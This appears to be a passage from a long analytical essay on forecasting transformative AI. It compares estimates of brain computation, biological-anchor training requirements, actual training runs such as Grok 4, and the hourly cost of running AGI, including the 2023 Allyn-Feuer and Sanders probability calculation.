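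The evolution anchor covers all the computation in animal brains since neurons first appeared, about 600 million years or 1e16 seconds ago. Cotra assumed that the typical animal over this period was like a nematode, a tiny worm with a few thousand synapses, and performed 1e4 FLOP/s. With 1e21 alive at a time, animals together performed 1e25 FLOP/s, or 1e25 × 1e16 = 1e41 FLOP over the whole period. Today's seven billion or so people would add 7e24 FLOP/s, almost as much as the worms, but people have existed for too little of that time to change the total much.

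This total could be too high, because researchers could use smaller populations than evolution did and measure success more reliably. It could also be too low, because it covers only the animals' neurons, and repeating evolution would also require simulating the animals' environment. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) reviews such criticisms and offers an alternative estimate based on thermodynamics.

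The weights in the table come from a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all six anchors are much too low.

| Anchor | FLOP/s assumed | Effective horizon | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e15 (brain) | – | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1e16 (model) | 32 seconds | 1e31 | 15% |
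| Neural network, medium horizon | 1e16 (model) | 8.8 hours | 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1e16 (model) | 1 year | 1e38 | 20% |
| Genome | 1e16 (model) | 5 years | 3e33 | 10% |
| Evolution | 1e4 (nematode) | – | 1e41 | 10% |

### Replacing 1e15 with 1e20

Raising the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s by a factor of 100,000 raises the lifetime and genome anchors by the same factor. It can raise the neural network anchors by much more, because in Cotra's method the amount of training data also grows with the model's FLOP/s. A model that does ten times as much computation per second has ten times as many parameters and so needs about ten times as much data. By her rule of thumb, a model that takes ten times as much compute to run takes about 100 times as much to train.

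Whether that applies here depends on what the extra computation in a neuron is for. If proteins and dendrites follow fixed rules that are the same at every synapse, a network that imitates them has to do more arithmetic but has nothing more to learn, so its number of parameters can stay the same. If they store things the brain has learned, the network needs more parameters too.

| Anchor | Brain at 1e15 FLOP/s | Brain at 1e20, same number of parameters | Brain at 1e20, parameters rise in proportion |
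|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime (before ruling out affordable amounts) | 1e27 | 1e32 | 1e32 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1e31 | 1e36 | 1e41 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3e34 | 3e39 | 3e44 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1e38 | 1e43 | 1e48 |
| Genome | 3e33 | 3e38 | 3e38 |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 1e41 | 1e41 |

The evolution anchor stays the same because Cotra doesn't use the human brain figure to calculate it. But 1e4 FLOP/s for a nematode is also about one FLOP per second for each synapse. If a human synapse does 100,000 times as much, a worm's probably does too, which would raise the evolution anchor to 1e46 FLOP.

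Several of these totals are hard to believe. In the last column, training a model with a one-year horizon takes more computation than evolution used to produce the human brain, even when evolution's total is calculated with the higher figure for worms. A forecaster who accepts 1e20 therefore has good reason to reject the neural network anchors, at least in their original form.

### The 2023 totals

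Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do reject them. They think the lifetime anchor, which Cotra gave the least weight, is probably right, because people become competent adults after one lifetime of continuous experience. They multiply 1e21 FLOP/s by 30 years, or about 1e9 seconds, to get 1e30 FLOP.

That total uses the top of their range for the brain, and the bottom gives 1e29 FLOP. They also leave out the factor of 1,000 that Cotra added because machines learn less efficiently than people. Including it would raise the total to between 1e32 and 1e33. But their brain figure removes her main objection to the lifetime anchor. If a lifetime takes 1e29 FLOP or more, no company could have afforded that much training compute, which would explain why none has built a transformative model that way.

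Their other total starts from a white paper by Cerebras, a company that makes chips the size of an entire silicon wafer. Cerebras described a language model with about 1e14 parameters, roughly one for each synapse in the brain. It suggested that 1,000 of its CS-2 computers could train this model in a year on 300 billion tokens, the amount of text OpenAI used for GPT-3. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put this at 8e26 FLOP and multiply it by three corrections:

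- 1,000 for the complexity of real neurons
- 10,000 for the larger amount of data a person takes in
- 10 because Cerebras assumed that the network could do without nine-tenths of its connections

Together these corrections multiply the total by 1e8, raising it to 8e34 FLOP. The starting figure appears to be a miscalculation. At 5e15 FLOP/s each, 1,000 CS-2s can perform only 1.6e26 FLOP in a year, so the same corrections give 1.6e34 FLOP.

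The correction for data causes a bigger problem. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that at least a million nerve fibres carry signals into the brain and that each can send 100 bits per second, which gives 1e8 bits per second in total. Over 30 years of 16-hour days, that comes to about 5e16 bits, or 10,000 times the 5e12 bits in GPT-3's training text. They count each token as 16 bits, so 1e8 bits per second is about 6 million tokens per second. A language model like the one Cerebras described runs its whole network once for every token, so the corrected total covers running a brain-sized network about 6 million times for every waking second.

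Elsewhere, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that neurons make 100 decisions per second. The brain receives signals from its million fibres at the same time and doesn't repeat all its work for every 16 bits. Running the network 6 million times per second instead of 100 multiplies the computation by 60,000, which is nearly the whole difference between 1e30 and 8e34. They think the higher total is probably closer to the truth because it may reflect the bottlenecks of real hardware. But it seems to come mostly from treating sensory input like a stream of text. If their brain figure is right, 1e30 follows from it much more directly.

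Their final range is 1e30 to 1e35 FLOP. At $2.50 per hour for an H100 chip, their optimistic price for 2023, training would cost between $700 billion and $70 quadrillion.

### Comparison with actual training runs

xAI released Grok 4 in 2025 after a training run of about 5e26 FLOP, one of the largest with a public estimate. The table converts this and two earlier runs into the time a single brain would take to do the same amount of computation.

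| Training run | FLOP | Brain at 1e15 FLOP/s | Brain at 1e20 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar (2019) | 1e23 | 3 years | 17 minutes |
| PaLM, a Google language model (2022) | 2.5e24 | 80 years | 7 hours |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5e26 | 16,000 years | 58 days |

If the brain performs 1e20 FLOP/s, Grok 4 learned to write software and answer university-level questions using as much computation as a baby's brain performs in two months. Machine learning would then use computation far more efficiently than the brain, at least for skills that can be learned from text. That is possible, but it would weaken the case for using the brain's FLOP/s to estimate how much computation AGI needs.

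If the brain runs at 1e15 FLOP/s, Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP of training equals 500 lifetimes of brain computation, yet Grok 4 still couldn't do most people's jobs. So either a lifetime of brain computation achieves much more than the same number of FLOP in today's training runs, or 1e15 is too low. Cotra had allowed for machines learning less efficiently by multiplying the lifetime figure by 1,000, which gave 1e27 FLOP, still more than Grok 4's training used.

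A training run would need about 2,000 times Grok 4's compute to reach the lower 2023 total, and about 160 million times to reach 8e34 FLOP. The median for a short horizon is 20,000 times Grok 4's compute, although better algorithms since 2020 have reduced the amount needed.

### Whether a lifetime includes what evolution supplied

A baby's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, so counting only the computation since birth could leave out most of the computation that produced an adult brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that evolution can pass its results to a baby only through the genome. The genome holds a few billion bits, many of them repetitive. They find it implausible that so little information could usefully contain the results of vastly more computation than a brain does in a lifetime.

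That argument is convincing about knowledge. At the measured precision of 4.7 bits per synapse, the strengths of even 1e14 synapses would take up about 5e14 bits, some 80,000 times what the genome holds, so most of what an adult knows must come from experience. But a short answer can take enormous effort to find, just as a thief might have to try every combination to open a safe. So the genome could contain a compact and very good learning method that took evolution 1e41 FLOP to discover.

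AI researchers don't have to search as evolution did, however. They can design learning methods by reasoning and small experiments, then test the promising ones at full scale. On this view, the genome corresponds to the code researchers write, and a childhood to one training run. The lifetime anchor then leaves out the compute needed to discover the method, which could be small or large depending on how good researchers are at finding one.

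### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, thought the whole approach was mistaken. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a blog summary of the dispute, he reluctantly suggested that any anchor for training should lie somewhere between evolution and a human childhood. Evolution finds good designs by blind chance, while a child's brain learns as much as it can from each experience. He expected new kinds of AI to learn more like the child, which would reduce the computation required.

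Cotra's estimates of the computation in a childhood and in evolution differ by 17 orders of magnitude, so this suggestion hardly narrows the forecast. Most of her medians already lie between the two. The main disagreement is about whether anyone can predict how much computation a method will need before it has been invented.

Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* accepts most of the specific criticisms of the method, but argues that the anchors still help set limits on when transformative AI might arrive, even if they can't give a date. The total computation done by evolution is the natural upper limit, because a search of that size did produce human intelligence. This limit is weaker if simulating the animals' environment would also take a lot of computation.

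### How the forecast has fared

Cotra turned training compute into dates by forecasting when a developer could afford it. According to Epoch AI, her main assumptions were that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years, and that spending on a single training run would grow to at most 1% of the largest country's GDP. These assumptions gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. By 2022 she had moved it to 2040.

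Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, concludes that most of Ajeya Cotra's assumptions held up well but that her forecast date now looks about twenty years too late. It draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared her assumptions with data from Epoch AI. Crox also reviewed Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which added the possibility that AI speeds up AI research and moved the median to 2043. Both forecasters were roughly right about spending and the price of computation. Their big mistake was to underestimate progress in algorithms, which became about three times as efficient each year instead of the assumed 1.3 times.

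Cotra relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers couldn't measure and optimise it as directly. She said she spent less time on this part of the forecast than on any other. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones like matching AlexNet.

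"Effective compute", which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year, while the forecasts implied 3.6-fold. Over five years, that error compounds to more than 200-fold. When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, the median moved to 2030. Astral Codex Ten notes that this matches current expectations, which makes the model look more reasonable but doesn't confirm it, since nobody knows yet when AGI will arrive.

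The same figures can be used to compare current models with the anchors. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year from 2020 to 2025, one FLOP in 2025 was equivalent to about 240 FLOP in 2020. Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP of training compute would then be equivalent to about 1e29 FLOP with the 2020 algorithms Cotra used as her standard. That is ten times her median for the lifetime anchor and about a hundredth of her median for a short horizon.

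The choice among the anchors seems to have mattered less than the rate of progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, keeping only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast, because the very high and very low anchors roughly cancel out. The retrospective also argues that the shortest horizons are already ruled out, since AI models can do tasks that take people hours and AGI has still not arrived. This confuses the length of task a model can complete with how long it has to wait for feedback in training. Language models learn much of what they know by predicting the next word, so their success at longer tasks is evidence that training with a short horizon can go further than Cotra feared.

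Her doubt that a transformative model could run on as little as 1e12 FLOP/s also looks weaker. Some language models already do a wide range of work on less than that when they produce text at the speed of human speech. They aren't AGIs, and later models may need to be much larger, but a lot of skilled work doesn't require a brain-sized network.

Yudkowsky expected AGI before 2050, either because existing methods would succeed early or because researchers would invent better ones. Nothing since has contradicted that, but the new kind of AI he predicted has not appeared, and most progress has come from steady growth in computing. The blogger Nostalgebraist thought the forecast depended almost entirely on assuming that hardware would keep improving. He was right that one or two inputs could dominate the result, but the most important one turned out to be algorithms, which he had mentioned only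 in passing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also guessed that algorithms would improve faster, and criticised Cotra for using single values for such inputs, which made the forecast look more certain than it was.

Rapid growth also reduces how much the brain estimate affects the forecast date of AGI. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, raising the training requirement by five orders of magnitude delays AGI by about five years, and raising it by ten delays AGI by about ten. At the slower rate in the original forecasts, the delays would be about nine and eighteen years. But spending can't keep growing this fast forever, and once it slows, each extra order of magnitude will take much longer.

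## From brain FLOP/s to the cost of running AGI

Training an AGI is a one-time cost, but the developer also pays for every hour it runs. An AGI can therefore replace human labour widely only if its hourly running cost competes with wages. At 2023 chip prices, running an AGI would cost $2.50 an hour if it needed 1e15 FLOP/s and $250,000 an hour if it needed 1e20 FLOP/s.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set the target at $25 an hour. About 90% of the world's workers earn less than that, so the target is generous to AGI. But the $25 has to cover the chips, a share of the training bill and, for physical jobs, a robot body. They suggest about $8 for each. They also consider a $200,000 robot that lasts 20,000 hours, which would cost $10 an hour and leave $15 for computation.

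### The price of an hour

The calculation assumes that an H100 chip does 1e15 useful FLOP/s and rents for $2.50 an hour. The lowest cloud price that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders found in May 2023 was $4.76 an hour. They assumed that a very large buyer would pay about half as much, and thought the price could never fall below about $1, the cost of the chip and its electricity. Their range of 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s would take 100,000 to a million H100s, which would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. The same computation on the Cerebras CS-2 would cost $3 million to $30 million an hour.

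The table applies the same prices to lower estimates of the brain's computation.

| FLOP/s | Source of the estimate | H100s | Cost per hour | Electricity per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e15 | Carlsmith's best guess | 1 | $2.50 | $0.10 |
| 1e17 | Top of Carlsmith's preferred range | 100 | $250 | $10 |
| 5e17 | Smallest Branch-ELM, skipping idle synapses | 500 | $1,250 | $50 |
| 1e20 | Bottom of the 2023 range | 100,000 | $250,000 | $10,000 |
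| 1e21 | Top of the 2023 range | 1 million | $2.5 million | $100,000 |

If Carlsmith's best guess is right, and AGI needs no more computation than a brain, chips were already cheap enough in 2023. At the top of his preferred range, they would have to become more than ten times cheaper. For the 2023 range of 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s, they would have to become more than 10,000 times cheaper at the low end and more than 100,000 times cheaper at the high end.

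Three years of progress since then makes little difference to gaps this large. In 2023, FLOP/s per dollar was growing by about 27% a year, which would double it by 2026. Cotra assumed that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, which later data roughly confirmed. That would increase FLOP/s per dollar by a factor of 2.3 over the same period. At these rates, 1e20 FLOP/s would cost $110,000 to $120,000 an hour in 2026, and 1e15 FLOP/s would cost a little over a dollar.

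The purchase price of an H100 gives a similar figure. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on an economic model of AI automation, puts the price at about $30,000 and estimates that computing hardware loses about 30% of its value each year. The chip therefore loses about $9,000 in its first year, or about $1 an hour, excluding electricity, cooling and networking.

### Electricity

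Electricity is a small part of the cost today, but it will matter more if chips become much cheaper. An H100 draws 700 watts at full load. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders double this for other electronics, double it again for cooling, then halve it because the chip doesn't always run at full load. The result is 1.4 kilowatts, which costs 10 cents an hour at $0.07 per kilowatt-hour.

For an AGI that runs on 1e21 FLOP/s, electricity alone would cost 4,000 times the $25 target. They calculate that 100 million such AGIs, at about a gigawatt each, would use 1e17 watts, roughly the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

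More efficient chips could greatly reduce the electricity bill. *GATE* uses a theoretical maximum of 4e15 FLOP per joule for conventional chips, about 5,600 times what an H100 achieves on these assumptions. At that efficiency, 1e21 FLOP/s would take 250 kilowatts and cost $17.50 an hour. So the known limits of conventional chips don't rule out an electricity bill below $25 an hour, but engineers are unlikely to get close to those limits by 2043. Energy efficiency rose 1.8-fold between NVIDIA's previous systems and the H100 generation, over about three years. Fifteen years at that rate would give only a 19-fold improvement.

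### How the 16% probability is calculated

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders combine uncertainty about how much computation an AGI will need with uncertainty about how much cheaper computation will become. For the computation needed, they use their ten equally likely levels, from 1e16 FLOP/s or less to 1e25 or more.

For the second, they start from the 27% annual trend. They estimate that another fifteen years of it would make chips about 38 times as cost-effective and leave five years to manufacture enough of them before 2043. They expect progress to slow, partly because the H100 generation offered no more transistors per dollar than the one before. Nearly all of its gain came from getting more computation out of each transistor. They give only a 0.3% chance that some other device will replace the transistor in time.

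They assign a 2% chance to no hardware improvement, 50% to a 10-fold improvement, 40% to 100-fold, 6% to 1,000-fold and 2% to 10,000-fold or more. On a logarithmic scale, these average to a 36-fold improvement, almost exactly the trend, so the hardware half of the forecast is not especially pessimistic.

The two lists give 50 combinations. The table shows the cost per hour for the five lowest compute levels. The other five levels cost at least $250 an hour, even with a 10,000-fold improvement.

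| Hardware improvement | Chance | 1e16 FLOP/s | 1e17 | 1e18 | 1e19 | 1e20 | Levels under $25 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $25 | $250 | $2,500 | $25,000 | $250,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 10-fold | 50% | $2.50 | $25 | $250 | $2,500 | $25,000 | 1 | 5.0% |
| 100-fold | 40% | $0.25 | $2.50 | $25 | $250 | $2,500 | 2 | 8.0% |
| 1,000-fold | 6% | $0.025 | $0.25 | $2.50 | $25 | $250 | 3 | 1.8% |
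| 10,000-fold | 2% | $0.0025 | $0.025 | $0.25 | $2.50 | $25 | 4 | 0.8% |

Each combination's probability is the chance of its hardware outcome multiplied by 10%. With a 10-fold improvement, only the lowest compute level costs less than $25, adding 50% × 10% = 5% to the total. With a 100-fold improvement, two levels cost less than $25, and each adds 4%. The probabilities of all ten combinations under $25 sum to 15.6%, or about 16%.

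In all ten combinations, the AGI uses less computation than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate for the brain. If AGI at human cost exists by 2043, they are at least 99% sure it will be because AGI needs far less computation than a brain. Their brain estimate matters because it sets the centre of the ten levels.

The 16% total excludes combinations that cost exactly $25, which together have a 10% probability. Including them would raise the total to 26%. Excluding them is reasonable because they would leave no money for training or robots, but each level stands for a range of values, some of which would cost less than $25. Counting half of their probability would give a total of about 21%. The total would fall to 5.8% if an AGI had to undercut the world's median worker, which would require a cost below about $1 an hour.

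### Lowering the brain estimate

If the brain does a tenth as much computation as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think, and all ten levels fall by the same factor, one more level becomes affordable under each hardware outcome. Each level has a 10% weight, so the total rises by ten percentage points to 25.6%, in line with Sanders's rough estimate.

Lowering the levels by five orders of magnitude centres them on 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s, the range Cotra assumed for the brain, and raises the total probability to 65.6%. It stays well below 100% because the ten levels now run from 1e11 to 1e20 FLOP/s, which leaves a 40% chance that AGI needs 1e17 FLOP/s or more.

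The overall forecast multiplies this probability by nine others:

- 60% that researchers invent the algorithms for AGI
- 40% that AGIs can learn faster than people do
- 60% that cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers
- 46% that manufacturers produce enough chips and power
- 70% that regulation doesn't prevent AGI by 2043, and 90% that delays caused by AI itself don't
- 70% that war doesn't prevent it, 90% that pandemics don't, and 95% that severe depressions don't

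Together, these nine multiply to 2.5%.

| Compute levels for AGI | Chance of costing under $25 an hour | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|
| As published, 1e16 to 1e25 | 15.6% | 0.4% |
| One order of magnitude lower | 25.6% | 0.6% |
| Five orders of magnitude lower | 65.6% | 1.6% |
| Low cost certain | 100% | 2.5% |

Correcting the brain estimate by a factor of 100,000 therefore only quadruples the forecast if nothing else changes. Even if AGI were certain to be cheap to run, the forecast would still be far below the 10% given by the least optimistic contest judge.

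### Why the other probabilities would change

Some of the other nine probabilities should rise if AGI needs less computation, most clearly the 46% for chip and power production. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders write that manufacturing will be easy if AGI needs about 100,000 silicon wafers and almost impossible if it needs a billion. They estimate that doing a tenth of the world's paid work would take about 250 million AI workers running at once. At 1e15 FLOP/s each, those workers would need 250 million H100s. In early 2023, NVIDIA was making roughly a million chips of the previous generation a year. With chips 100 times better, 2.5 million would be enough. At 50 chips per wafer, these would take 50,000 wafers, or about two and a half years of NVIDIA's output at the early 2023 rate. If chip production were certain, the forecast with the lower brain estimate would rise from 1.6% to 3.6%.

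The 40% probability of fast learning also depends partly on hardware. People take 20 to 30 years to learn a complex job. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect the hardware for human-scale AI to arrive only shortly before 2043, so AGIs would have to learn much faster than people to be ready in time. If one H100 is enough, that hardware existed in 2023, and an AGI could have many more years to learn. Doubling this probability to 80%, as an illustration, would bring the forecast to about 7%.

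Christiano objected more generally that the forecast requires success in every area separately, even though good results in one can make up for poor results in another. For instance, very efficient algorithms could compensate for slow hardware progress. He withdrew part of this criticism because the ten compute levels allow for AGIs more efficient than brains. Sanders replied that each probability is conditional on success at the earlier steps, which is the correct way to multiply them.

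Sanders is right about the method, but it means the probabilities have to change together when an earlier assumption changes. By the essay's own admission, multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". The 1.6% figure is best read as the effect of the brain estimate on one step. Someone who accepted 1e15 FLOP/s and re-estimated the other steps would probably get a higher number, though most of the remaining pessimism comes from algorithms, robots, regulation and war, which have little to do with the brain.

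### What an hour of a current model costs

Language model prices give another estimate of the cost of AI labour. Suppose a developer charges $20 per million output tokens and the model writes 50 tokens a second. In an hour it produces 180,000 tokens, which cost $3.60, about a seventh of the $25 target.

But $3.60 is the price of an hour of text, while the target is the price of an hour of human-equivalent work at nearly any job. Current models can't do most jobs from start to finish at any price. For the tasks they can do, the cost depends on how much text each task takes. A short report might cost a few cents. A hard problem might take a thousand simultaneous attempts, which would cost $3,600 an hour. Even seven copies running at once would cost slightly more than $25 an hour.

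The developer may also charge for the text the model reads, and someone may have to check the results. If an employee on $50 an hour spends half the time checking, the checking alone uses up the $25. Physical jobs would also need a robot.

The token price also casts doubt on converting FLOP/s directly into dollars. At two FLOP per parameter, a model that uses 50 billion parameters for each token needs about 5e12 FLOP/s to write 50 tokens a second. At the 2023 paper's rate of $2.50 an hour for 1e15 FLOP/s, that would cost just over one cent an hour. The price of $3.60 is nearly 300 times as high. Part of the difference may be profit, training costs or the use of a larger model. But chips that generate text also spend much of their time fetching the model's parameters from memory, so they do far less arithmetic than they are rated for. If an AGI used its chips a tenth as efficiently as the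 2023 paper assumes, running it on 1e15 FLOP/s would cost $25 an hour instead of $2.50.

### Running cost in the GATE model

Economists who model automation can avoid choosing one running cost for all work. *GATE* arranges tasks from easiest to hardest and gives each its own minimum running compute, which rises exponentially with difficulty. The model then counts "digital workers", each of which does as much of a task as one person:

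Digital workers on a task = running compute assigned to the task ÷ running compute needed per worker

The paper uses 1e15 FLOP/s as the speed of an H100. For a task that takes 1e15 FLOP/s per worker, one $30,000 chip can run one digital worker. If the task takes 1e20 FLOP/s, one worker needs 100,000 chips, which cost $3 billion.

In *GATE*, the cost of running an AI model also depends on how much compute was used to train it. Extra computation while the model works, such as running many attempts, can often get it to do a task slightly beyond its abilities. *GATE* assumes that making up for a tenfold shortfall in training compute takes 10 to 100 times as much running compute, so a digital worker that would otherwise cost $2.50 an hour would cost $25 to $250. If a task is too far beyond the model's training, no amount of running compute is enough.

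Running costs also fall as algorithms improve. According to studies cited in *GATE*, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves roughly once a year. If the first AGI needed 1e20 FLOP/s, about 17 halvings would bring that down to 1e15. *GATE* cautions that progress may lower the cost of existing abilities faster than it creates new ones, so this rate is a better guide to how quickly an AGI would become affordable than to when the first one will appear.

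Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put probabilities on the compute needed to run AGI, while *GATE* lets users change its settings and compare the results. *GATE* also has an optional feature for uncertainty about how many tasks AI can automate with a given amount of training compute. With this feature on, the model's decision-maker considers several possible curves relating the two, some of which level off before AI can do every task. As AI systems improve, the decision-maker rules out the curves that no longer fit and adjusts investment.

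This doubt can slow investment in AI, and therefore automation, because the decision-maker may be spending on systems that never become fully capable. But the true curve in the simulation always reaches full automation, so the feature can show how much caution delays AGI, but not the probability that AGI will cost less than $25 an hour by 2043.
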